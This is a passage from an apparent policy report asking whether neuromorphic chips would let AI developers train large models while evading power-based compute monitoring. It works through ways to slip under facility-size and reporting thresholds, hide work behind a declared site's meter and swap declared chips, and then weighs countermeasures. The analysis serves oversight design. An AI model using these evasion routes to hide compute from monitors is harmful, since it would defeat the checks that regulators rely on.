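Intel also claims that Loihi systems can perform inference and solve optimisation problems with a hundredth of the energy of conventional processors. Optimisation problems, such as planning railway timetables, have little in common with running a language model. The measured factor of about 2 is therefore a better guide to Loihi 2's energy savings on language models than Intel's factor of 100.

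SpiNNaker2, from the Technical University of Dresden, uses many small conventional processor cores to simulate neurons. Smolaks reports that the Dresden system has five million cores. SpiNNcloud, the project's spin-off company, claims that in some applications its design produces 78 times as many tokens per watt as current GPUs. The claim can't be checked without knowing the model, the GPU and the batch size. IBM's results for a single model ranged from 2.2 to 73 times, depending on the GPU and the number of requests.

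Smolaks also describes Darwin Monkey, a Chinese system from 2025 with a billion artificial neurons and 100 billion connections. It draws 2 kW and has run DeepSeek language models, but calculating k would also require its speed, its accuracy, and the energy a GPU needs for the same work.

Some spiking language models are much larger than the ones run on these systems, but they haven't run on neuromorphic chips. SpikingBrain, a family of models that Chinese researchers released in 2025, ran on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. It is evidence that large spiking models can work, but the energy that neuromorphic hardware would save on them hasn't been measured. Xu and colleagues claim energy savings of up to 13 times over 4-bit models for their own spiking design, but this figure is an estimate.

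### Why small sensing tasks give larger factors

The largest savings come from tasks that a GPU does especially badly. TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* describes a test in which a neuromorphic chip classified images using 99.5 per cent less energy than a GTX 1080, a gaming GPU from 2016. The chip took 76.7 per cent less time, making it 4.3 times as fast, and the rest of the 200-fold saving came from drawing about 47 times less power. A small model can't keep a large GPU busy, but the GPU still draws a lot of power.

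The result of about 1,000 has a similar explanation. The model received tiny images one pixel at a time and had to respond to each pixel before the next arrived. A Jetson has over a thousand arithmetic cores, and nearly all of them are idle in such a test. The comparison is fair for a device that must react instantly to a sensor, but not for a data centre.

Intel lists other small tasks for the first Loihi chip, including controlling a robot arm and recognising smells. In most of them, the chip drew far less than 1 watt, while ordinary processors drew tens to hundreds of watts. These figures are for power, so they give the energy saving only if both systems took the same time.

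Sensors also suit event-driven chips because their signals change little. A camera pointed at an empty corridor may send almost nothing for hours, and the chip can stay inactive. A language model has to process every token, and in the models that Yan and colleagues examined, about a third of the units were active at each step.

Energy savings are also harder to achieve with larger models, which need many more chips. A sensing model usually fits on one chip, but the full 370-million-parameter model, with all its layers, would need 31. At the same density, a trillion-parameter model would need about 84,000. If it generated text for one user at a time, nearly all of those chips would be idle at any moment, and even idle chips draw some power. An operator would have to serve many users at once to keep the chips busy, but GPUs are also most efficient when serving many users.

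TechTarget mentions a more demanding test, in which a spiking network on Loihi handled tasks that depend on remembering earlier inputs. The network was two to three times as energy-efficient as conventional hardware. This is much closer to the language-model results than to the gains of 100 times or more.

### What researchers have trained on neuromorphic chips

Researchers trained all the language models in these hardware tests on conventional chips. Zhu and colleagues wrote GPU software to train theirs. The software cut memory use by 61 per cent, but on a GPU, not on Loihi 2.

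IBM's 3-billion-parameter model was first trained on a trillion tokens at 16-bit precision. At about six operations per parameter for each token, this took about 1.8×10^22 FLOP, which is above the level at which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require approval. NorthPole wasn't used for that training, so its efficiency couldn't have helped anyone hide it.

Preparing a model for NorthPole can take a lot of conventional computing too. DeBole and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model further on eight H100s for up to two weeks to restore the accuracy it lost when they reduced its precision. At 0.96 kW per chip, two weeks of training would use about 2,600 kWh, enough to run the finished model on its six NorthPole servers for almost 11 days.

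The clearest example of training on a neuromorphic chip is still the small network that Renner and colleagues trained on Loihi to recognize handwritten digits. Intel also lists learning new smells and gestures among the chip's demonstrations. These tasks are so much smaller than training a language model that their energy use is a poor guide to that of a 10^25 FLOP training run.

Memory is one obstacle to larger training runs. Ordinary training stores the parameters at high precision along with running averages of their recent changes, which typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 3 billion parameters would need 48 gigabytes, but IBM's 16 cards have 3 gigabytes of core memory in total. Training also has to store results from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. Designers could add separate memory, but that would reduce the energy saving.

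Another possibility is a learning method in which each connection adjusts using only nearby signals. This would suit neuromorphic chips and reduce how much they have to store. But TechTarget notes that such methods haven't matched the best results on large problems when used alone.

No one appears to have published a measurement of k for training a language model on neuromorphic hardware. There is therefore no published evidence of an energy saving that bears on thresholds that count training compute.

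### How large the existing systems are

IBM's full rack comes closest to data-centre hardware. It has 288 NorthPole cards in 18 servers and can perform 6×10^16 8-bit operations per second, which is about 30 H100-equivalents. DeBole and colleagues extrapolate from their six-server measurement that the full rack would draw about 30 kW. About 330 such racks, or 95,000 cards, would match the computing capacity of a 10 MW facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents.

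Those racks would also draw about 10 MW. NorthPole therefore has roughly the same peak computing rate per watt as an H100 server when both use 8-bit numbers. At 4 bits, the rack's peak rate almost doubles. NorthPole's main advantage is that it can stay busy with fewer requests. A monitor who assumed that a 10 MW site held H100s would estimate its peak capacity about correctly even if it were full of NorthPole cards.

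Hala Point is harder to convert because the estimate depends on which result is used. At 15 trillion operations per joule and 2.6 kW, it would be equivalent to about 20 H100s. The prompt-reading test suggests about four. Hala Point has enough chips for 48 copies of the 24-chip system, which could together read about 318,000 tokens a second, while a single H100 read up to 84,600 with the same model.

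By either estimate, Hala Point has less than 1 per cent of the 10 MW facility's capacity. To match the facility, Darwin Monkey, at 2 kW, would need a k of about 5,000, far above any measured result for a language model.

The public record can't rule out a larger secret system. A builder using NorthPole chips could also avoid two of the usual checks on AI chips. GlobalFoundries makes NorthPole with a 12-nanometre process, so it doesn't need TSMC's most advanced factories. Its memory is on the chip, so it doesn't need the high-bandwidth memory that only three firms produce. But 95,000 cards would still be a large order, and they would need thousands of servers.

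Most neuromorphic products on sale are for small devices. BrainChip, an Australian company, began taking orders for processor boards in 2022, and Frontgrade Gaisler is adding BrainChip's design to chips for spacecraft. In 2025 the Dutch company Innatera launched a chip that recognises simple patterns in sensor data using microwatts. SpiNNcloud is supplying a larger system to Leipzig University, but it is meant to simulate 10.5 billion neurons.

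IBM connected its NorthPole servers to its cloud software, but Smolaks reported in October 2025 that the company had no plans to sell the system. Dharmendra Modha, who founded the programme and blogs as dmodha, announced in June 2026 that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had tested IBM's AI processor in flight. In July, he wrote that US defence agencies had provided more than $225 million in funding for the programme since 2008. In August, he announced his new role as head of an undisclosed startup.

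### Reasons to expect larger gains, and reasons for doubt

Developers have good reason to think the hardware can improve. NorthPole's 12-nanometre process is several generations older than those of the GPUs it competed with, so the same design could use less energy if made on a newer process. Companies are also finding more uses for small language models, which fit more easily into on-chip memory. DeBole and colleagues have worked out how to place a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model on 440 cards in two racks, but they report no measurements for it.

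Loihi 2 might gain most from serving many users at once. Abreu and colleagues tested one sequence at a time, which left most chips idle while the model was writing. If the chips could store each user's running summary and work on different users' text in turn, writing might take little more energy than reading, or close to 3.7 mJ per token (1.1 mJ with the sparser model). If the L4's energy use were proportional to model size, it would need about 6.4 mJ per token for a model this small. The ratio of the L4's energy use to Loihi 2's, k, would then be between 1.7 and about 6, which is a saving but still below 10.

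Zhu and colleagues compared their design with ordinary transformers at three sizes, up to 2.7 billion parameters, and found that its performance improved faster with more training. They project that it would catch up at about 10^23 FLOP, which is about 60 times the 1.6×10^21 FLOP used in their largest run. If the projection holds, developers could choose a model that suits neuromorphic chips without giving up quality.

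Smolaks adds that the largest systems have grown from millions of neurons to billions in a decade, and expects them to have as many as the human cerebral cortex soon. But neuron count is a poor measure of useful computing, and Smolaks expects the technology's success to depend on software.

The most prominent sceptic is Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. TechTarget reports that he thinks it is hard to show clear, repeatable gains from spiking systems on commercially important tasks. Critics in the same webinar argued that spikes are a poor way to represent the numbers in modern models, and that analogue chips lose much of their advantage once designers count conversion, storage and communication. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, but the argument fits both the measured language-model results and Yan and colleagues' models of spiking hardware.

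GPUs are also improving quickly. At 40 per cent a year, they become 2.2 times as efficient in a little over two years, and the L4 came out in 2023. NorthPole's advantage over the best GPU in IBM's test may therefore have disappeared already, unless IBM has improved NorthPole too. A new kind of chip has to stay ahead for the years its developers need to write software and arrange production.

Developing neuromorphic hardware is hard to finance. OpenAI had agreed to buy $51 million worth of hardware from Rain AI, a neuromorphic startup, but Rain AI failed to raise the $150 million it needed to continue development. The hardware never appeared, and by October 2025 the startup was looking for a buyer.

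Smolaks expects neuromorphic chips to be widely deployed between 2030 and 2040 and thinks they could eventually take more than a fifth of the market for computing chips if some of the early claims prove true. TechTarget's writer expects them to remain niche in the near to medium term, mainly in devices outside data centres.

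## Recalculating detection for more efficient hardware

With H100s, the base case of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs 42 MW. Hardware that did the same training with 1/k of the energy would need 42/k MW. The figures below come from this division, using assumed values of k, and are not published estimates. Nobody has published a measurement of k for training a language model on neuromorphic hardware.

| k | Facility power | Energy over 90 days | Likely cooling equipment |
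|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 MW | 90 GWh | Cooling towers or large chiller plants |
| 2 | 21 MW | 45 GWh | The same |
| 10 | 4.2 MW | 9 GWh | Air-cooled chillers |
| 100 | 420 kW | 0.9 GWh | Small chillers or packaged units |
| 1,000 | 42 kW | 0.09 GWh | Ordinary air conditioning |

A k of 2 makes little difference to detection by satellite imagery. The facility is still twice the size at which detection starts to fail, and ordinary chips will bring the same reduction in about two years anyway.

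A k of 10 affects detection much more. At 4.2 MW, the facility no longer has the cooling towers that make a data centre stand out, and Clymer's image classifier was not tested on any sites in that size range.

At a k of 100, the facility would probably also be exempt from the reporting rules. Its IT power would be about 350 kW, below the 500 kW threshold for mandatory reporting to the EU's database and the 1 MW threshold for the proposed US survey. At a k of 1,000, it would draw about as much power as 40 American homes, or twice as much as the 16 H100s that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

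The base case falls below 10 MW at a k of about 4, below 1 MW at 42 and below 100 kW at 420. Other training runs cross those lines at different values:

| Training run, in 90 days | Power with H100s | k to fall below 10 MW | k to fall below 1 MW | k to fall below 100 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 420 MW | 42 | 420 | 4,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 42 MW | 4.2 | 42 | 420 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 MW | Already below | 4.2 | 42 |
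| 10^24 FLOP | 420 kW | Already below | Already below | 4.2 |

A developer who trains for a year instead of 90 days can divide every k in this table by four. The extra time hides a training run as well as a fourfold gain in efficiency would, and it requires no new hardware. Efficient chips would most weaken rules with high thresholds, since power data can hardly enforce rules with low thresholds today.

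An inspector who finds the facility could still underestimate its compute. If the inspector measured 4.2 MW and assumed the chips were H100s, they would calculate about 3,200 chips and 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, a tenth of the actual FLOP.

### Correcting for the rest of the facility

All of this assumes that the whole facility becomes k times as efficient. Most claims about neuromorphic hardware concern the chip, which is only part of a data centre's equipment. By Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's GB200 rack, all the IT equipment draws 1.74 times as much power as the AI chips alone, so the chips use about 57 per cent of IT power.

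If only the chips improve, the saving in IT power is

1.74 ÷ (1/k + 0.74)

With a k of 100, this comes to 1.74 ÷ 0.75, or 2.3. Even chips that used no energy would reduce IT power by a factor of only 2.35. The next table applies the formula to the base case, assuming cooling falls in proportion to IT power. Its last column shows the result if the other IT equipment also used a fifth as much energy.

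| k of the chips | Saving in IT power, chips only | Facility power, chips only | Facility power, other IT equipment improves fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 30 MW | 16 MW |
| 10 | 2.1 | 20 MW | 6.0 MW |
| 100 | 2.3 | 18 MW | 3.8 MW |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 18 MW | 3.6 MW |

Better chips alone never bring the base case below about 18 MW, so it stays in the range where satellite images are useful. To bring it below 10 MW with a chip-level k of 100, a developer would also have to cut the energy used by everything else in the servers and network by almost half.

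How much power the whole facility saves depends on where the chip's advantage comes from. If each chip does the same work as an H100 with a hundredth of the power, the developer needs as many chips as before, and probably as many servers and cables. But if each chip uses the same power as an H100 and works a hundred times as fast, the developer needs only a hundredth of the chips. It also needs fewer servers and less networking, so the facility's power use falls nearly a hundredfold.

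Putting memory beside the processing would mainly save energy within the chips' 57 per cent share, because an Nvidia chip's rated power already includes the high-bandwidth memory in its package. The server's own memory and processors would use less power only if the new chips needed less help from them. IBM's NorthPole servers give little reason to expect this, since the parts other than the cards used more than half of the power in the six-server test.

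Networking is harder to predict. Chips that send signals only when something changes might exchange less data. In ordinary training, however, chips have to combine their parameter updates, and the amount of data they exchange depends on the model's size and how the developer divides it, not on how much energy each multiplication uses. Chips with little memory would have to exchange more data, because the developer would have to spread the model over more chips.

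More efficient cooling would save little additional power. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), the PUE of the largest cloud companies' data centres has levelled off at around 1.1. Going from the base case's 1.2 to 1.1 would cut total power by 8 per cent.

### Hidden work on separate chips

The danger at a site inspectors already know about is that undeclared, efficient chips could share its power supply. Kimpson and colleagues' bound, β, applies to work hidden on the declared chips, where both energy and capacity limit the work. Work on separate chips isn't limited by the declared chips' capacity, so only the energy limit remains. If each hidden operation takes k times less energy than it would on a declared chip, the same unexplained energy can power k times as many operations.

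The slack that could hide 1.16 times an A100's capacity would therefore hide 11.6 times that capacity when k is 10. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their bound to several devices, so the table below only multiplies their results by k. The conditions in each row also apply to the rows below it.

| What the inspectors know or can assume | Hidden work on declared chips | Separate chips, k = 10 | Separate chips, k = 100 |
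|---|---|---|---|
| The power reading and the declared number format | 1.16 | 11.6 | 116 |
| Clock speed, memory use and the result of re-running the work | 0.34 | 3.4 | 34 |
| Hidden operations would take as much energy on a declared chip as those in a real language-model layer | 0.071 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| Overhead is that of a chip in use | 0.059 | 0.59 | 5.9 |

Here, k has to cover the hidden system's servers and cooling as well as its chips, because the meter measures the power they all use.

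The figure of 1.16 in the first row applies when declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity. With no need to leave free time, the operator could fill the declared chips completely, but the worst case would rise only to about 1.2, or 12 at a k of 10, if the inspectors take the A100's 400-watt limit into account. Without that limit, the energy formula gives 2.39, or 23.9 at a k of 10, because it assumes that an honest A100 might draw almost 800 watts. In the other rows, filling the declared chips makes almost no difference.

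At best, power accounting could rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP within a year for up to 5,400 H100s. That limit would fall to 540 at a k of 10 and to 54 at a k of 100, where the method would be of no use against any serious AI developer.

The hidden machines would still take up space. At about 30 H100-equivalents per NorthPole rack, hiding 11.6 times the capacity of a 1,000-chip cluster would take almost 390 racks, which anyone walking through the building would notice next to a declared cluster of 125 servers. An operator could avoid this by putting the racks elsewhere with their own generators, but then the meter at the declared site couldn't detect them, and inspectors would again have to search for a hidden facility.

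An operator could hide more work by replacing the declared chips. Suppose it declares H100s but fills the servers with chips that need a tenth of the energy. The declared work then uses a tenth of the energy that inspectors expect, and the rest can power nine times as much hidden work without changing the meter reading. In general, if the chips need 1/k of the energy, the hidden work can be k − 1 times the declared work. A more accurate meter wouldn't reveal the substitution. Re-running the declared work on real H100s wouldn't either, and it would make inspectors more confident in the wrong figure. They would have to open some of the servers and examine the chips.

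### Would facilities actually shrink?

Operators with more efficient chips could build smaller facilities, or they could keep the same facilities and do more computing. The history of the industry suggests that most would do more computing, which economists call a rebound effect. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, this effect requires both improving efficiency and elastic demand for computation, which means that people buy a lot more of it when its price falls.

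*The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports that data-centre workloads grew by 340 per cent over a period in which energy use grew by 20 to 70 per cent. Energy per workload therefore fell by a factor of about three, but total consumption still rose. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) cites the International Energy Agency's projection that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 415 in 2024, despite more efficient models and software.

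These totals don't prove that efficiency caused the growth, since demand for AI would have risen anyway. Meta's experience is more direct evidence. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Meta's electricity demand for AI kept rising because efficiency gains encouraged its developers to find new uses for AI.

If the operator of the base-case facility used a tenfold gain in energy efficiency to run more computation, the site would still draw 42 MW and be as easy to find as before. But it could do 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, ten times what a monitor using H100 figures would calculate. This rebound would therefore keep power data useful for locating facilities but make errors in estimating their computing capacity more serious.

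The rebound effect also depends on the operator, and it is most likely among the operators that worry monitors least. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes a performance effect, in which the same investment buys a better model, from an access effect, in which more actors can afford a model of a given quality. A leading company will mostly want better performance, so its sites will stay large. A state secretly trying to reach a particular capability has no reason to do more computing than it needs, and it has a strong incentive to keep its site small.

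Cost may limit the access effect, because using less energy doesn't necessarily make computing much cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks. For the base case's 35 MW of IT power, that is about $1.3 billion, including $910 million for the IT hardware. If the hardware lasts four years, using it for 90 days costs about $56 million. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the same period costs about $7 million. A developer who paid nothing for electricity but still bought the same amount of hardware would save only a small part of the total. The larger saving would come from needing a smaller building and less cooling and electrical equipment, which account for much of the remaining $400 million or so.

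Epoch AI has found that the price per watt of AI chips has stayed almost flat over time. If neuromorphic chips followed that pattern, a developer who needed a tenth of the power would also pay a tenth as much for chips. There is no particular reason to expect them to, because a chip can save energy by running more slowly and using more silicon, which would raise its price per watt.

With IBM's NorthPole, an operator could need more chips than with GPUs. Kashif and colleagues list 1,772 tokens a second for each card in IBM's 16-card test, about half of what an H100 produced with 16 requests at once. The cards used about a ninth of the energy per token, but matching the GPUs' output would take almost twice as many cards, and buying them would leave a record of orders and deliveries.

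Floor area might not fall either, but this would help a satellite analyst less than one might expect. A NorthPole rack draws less than a third as much power as a GB200 rack, so the heat is spread over a larger building. A large building with modest cooling looks like a warehouse with an office attached.

### If inference changes first

All the measured savings are for inference, so operators may well move inference to the new chips years before they can train on them. That move could still undermine rules about training, because on a site that does both, using less electricity for inference leaves more for training.

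A site might draw 40 MW, half for inference and half for declared training. If the operator secretly moves the inference to hardware with a k of 10, the inference will need 2 MW instead of 20. The other 18 MW could power almost 14,000 H100s, which could do about 4×10^25 FLOP in 90 days without changing the site's total power reading.

A monitor of a large mixed site can't ignore efficiency gains of even less than a factor of 2. With a k of 1.6, roughly NorthPole's advantage over the L4 once the rest of the server's power is included, the operator would free 7.5 MW. That could run about 5,800 H100s, which could perform 1.8×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, more than the EU threshold. This is only an illustration, because the 1.6 comes from a comparison with a 2023 GPU on a single small model.

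Developers also increasingly use inference to improve models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and training reinforces the good ones, so part of the training run is inference. If generating answers took half of a run's energy, a k of 10 for that half would reduce the energy of the whole run by a factor of 1.8. Ansari also lists methods that shift computation from training to use among the loopholes in training thresholds, since a model can often do better with more computation per answer. Chips that were efficient only at inference would reduce the energy needed to exploit this loophole.

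### Comparison with algorithmic progress

Better algorithms also reduce the size of the facility that a developer needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes about 15 months and a hundredfold reduction about two and a half years. Without any improvement in hardware, a model that takes 42 MW to train today would fall below the 10 MW threshold in less than ten months and take 7 MW after a year.

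By this measure, neuromorphic chips would add modestly to an existing problem, since a secret tenfold gain in efficiency would put a developer 15 months ahead of the trend. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing about policy, similarly expect algorithmic progress to force regulators to keep lowering their thresholds, and hardware progress to make any given threshold harder to enforce. Baker and colleagues think external sensors will be most useful in the early years of an agreement, because as dangerous capabilities need less computation, the share of computation that the sensors might miss becomes large enough to matter.

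However, better algorithms and more efficient chips affect power monitoring differently. A better algorithm lets a developer do more with 10^26 FLOP, but an H100 still uses the same energy per operation, so the monitor's estimate of the computation remains correct. A more efficient chip makes that estimate too low. Regulators can respond to better algorithms by lowering the threshold, but a lower threshold does not help if they have underestimated an operator's computing by a factor of ten.

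### Evidence to pair with power data

The simplest remedy is to stop using one conversion factor for every site. Operators would declare which types of chip they have and how many, and inspectors would measure the energy per operation of each type on realistic work. The declaration has to be accurate, because a few efficient chips can add a lot of capacity. If a fraction p of a site's power goes to hardware that is k times as efficient as the rest, its total capacity rises by a factor of

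1 + p(k − 1)

If a tenth of the site's power goes to hardware with a k of 10, the site has 1.9 times the capacity estimated from the H100 figure. With a k of 100, it has 10.9 times the estimate.

The choice of test matters just as much. Kashif and colleagues propose that regulators require every accelerator for small devices to have a published figure for its energy use per output on a standard benchmark. Their example is 0.0025 mJ for Intel's Loihi 2 to recognise a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 mJ for GPUs. That gives a k of 4,000 to 12,000, but the measured k for the same chip on language models was about 2. The Loihi figure also appears to be the one that Renner and colleagues measured above the system's background consumption, so it leaves out idle power. Published figures would be useful to a monitor only if they covered the whole system doing the kind of work the threshold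 applies to.

Conversion factors also need regular updates. If ordinary chips become 40 per cent more efficient each year, a factor based on the newest chips is wrong by 25 per cent after eight months and by a factor of two after two years. Inspectors can recalibrate for chips that are on sale by buying and measuring them, but they can't do this for chips they don't know exist.

The chip-hour check that Baker and colleagues describe doesn't need energy per operation. Inspectors compare the hours for which chips were active with

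declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

For example, if an operator declares 10^25 FLOP on H100s and the best achievable utilisation is 50 per cent, the work should take about 5.6 million chip-hours. If meters show 7 million chip-hours of activity, 1.4 million are unexplained, which is enough for about 2×10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

This would work for NorthPole, which has a known peak rate. It would be awkward for a spiking chip, because inspectors would have to agree on what counts as its peak rate and on when it is active. Parts of an event-driven chip may be idle even while the chip is working. Kashif and colleagues suggest a different measure for chips that can learn. Many of these chips can raise a one-bit flag whenever a connection changes, so a log could record the fraction of connections that changed. A low, steady value would suggest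 inference, and a sudden rise would suggest learning. However, the flags come from the operator's own chips, so inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had altered them.

Physical inspections don't depend on how much energy the hardware uses. Inspectors can count machines, open a random sample and look for rooms or cables that don't appear on the plans. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a facility's design during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. They also suggest that experts could strip a chip layer by layer and scan it to estimate what it can do, which could expose an operator who has put unfamiliar chips into declared servers. But inspectors can only visit sites they have found or have reason to suspect.

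Chip production records help with hidden sites too. Koopmanschap and Barten would track every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored facility. They argue that this works for facilities of any size, because it follows individual chips. Tracking gets harder when a violation needs fewer chips, since a small shipment is easier to steal, and eventually a small secret factory might make enough. Even then, they expect the factory to be easier to find than the data centre.

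The main question for neuromorphic chips is whether the records would include them. A registry based on high-bandwidth memory or TSMC's packaging would leave out NorthPole, which uses neither. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. A registry covering all of those factories would probably include NorthPole, which is made at 12 nanometres, but not chips made with older processes. Registering chips above a certain number of FLOP/s wouldn't be enough either, because spiking chips don't perform floating-point operations.

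People who work on a project can also provide evidence that doesn't depend on energy use. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might report a violation. New hardware would add chip designers and factory staff to the people who know about a project. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said many people at a chip manufacturer would normally hear about a change to an existing design. But AI is already taking over some of AI researchers' work, so a future project may need fewer people.

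The table compares these options. The readiness column uses Ansari's ratings where there are any.

| Evidence | Needs energy per operation | Helps against undeclared efficient chips | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power with a factor for each declared chip type | Yes | No | Deployable for coarse estimates |
| Regular recalibration | Yes | No | Possible for any chip on sale |
| Active chip-hours | No | Only if the chips are on the meters | Needs research |
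| Meters built into chips | No | No | Needs research |
| Inspections | No | Yes, at known or suspected sites | Deployable |
| Production records | No | Yes, if the registry covers them | Near-term |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | No | Yes | Could start soon, but effectiveness unclear |

Power data still belongs in this mixture because it is cheap and continuous, unlike inspections. If production records list 10,000 H100s at a site but the meter shows 2 MW, someone should find out where the rest of the chips are. An operator that has bought thousands of unfamiliar chips but whose electricity use has barely changed is also worth a visit, even if the power reading looks harmless by itself.

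### Preparing now or waiting

Kashif and colleagues argue that compute thresholds, model inspections and data audits all assume conventional hardware, and that regulators who don't act early will have to patch their rules after neuromorphic systems are in use. They want engineers and regulators to develop the measurements together, and to build features such as secure logs into the hardware from the start.

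The paper's main example is weaker than its argument. It uses NorthPole's advantage over an H100 to show that neuromorphic chips could stay under a FLOP threshold, and estimates that NorthPole performs about a hundred times fewer operations. But NorthPole runs ordinary neural networks without spikes, so a regulator can count its operations much as it would a GPU's. The concern about counting is more convincing for spiking chips like Loihi 2. The paper also focuses mostly on medical devices and vehicles, where a chip that keeps learning after it is sold complicates safety testing. Those products may well need new rules soon, but they have little to do with training a frontier model.

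For large-scale training, the better argument for starting early is that the tools take years to build. Ansari cites an estimate that developing meters inside AI chips would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips with meters to come into use. A programme that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and 2035. Smolaks expects neuromorphic chips to spread widely between 2030 and 2040. If regulators waited for a large efficiency gain before they started, neuromorphic chips could be in use for years before the meters were ready. Ansari adds that such schemes depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this may not last.

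Waiting has advantages too. Kashif and colleagues themselves describe a supply chain with small production runs, high design costs and unsolved problems of scale. They warn that local certification requirements would raise prices and hold back the low-power hardware that governments want to encourage. A rule written today could also fix the wrong measurement in law, such as the energy used to recognise digits. Better algorithms are already shrinking the facilities that monitors have to find, so an agency with a limited budget might do more good by working on that problem.

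Much of this disagreement goes away if one considers the cheap and expensive measures separately. Asking operators to declare all their AI chips, whatever the design, and including unusual chips in production records would cost little and be useful even if neuromorphic chips never catch on. Special meters for spiking hardware can wait until there is evidence that someone can train a large model on it. A reasonable trigger would be a measured k of about 4 for training on complete servers, compared with current GPUs, because the base case then drops below 10 MW. Regulators would need to fund the measurement themselves or require it from manufacturers, since a company or state with such a system might prefer not to publish the result.
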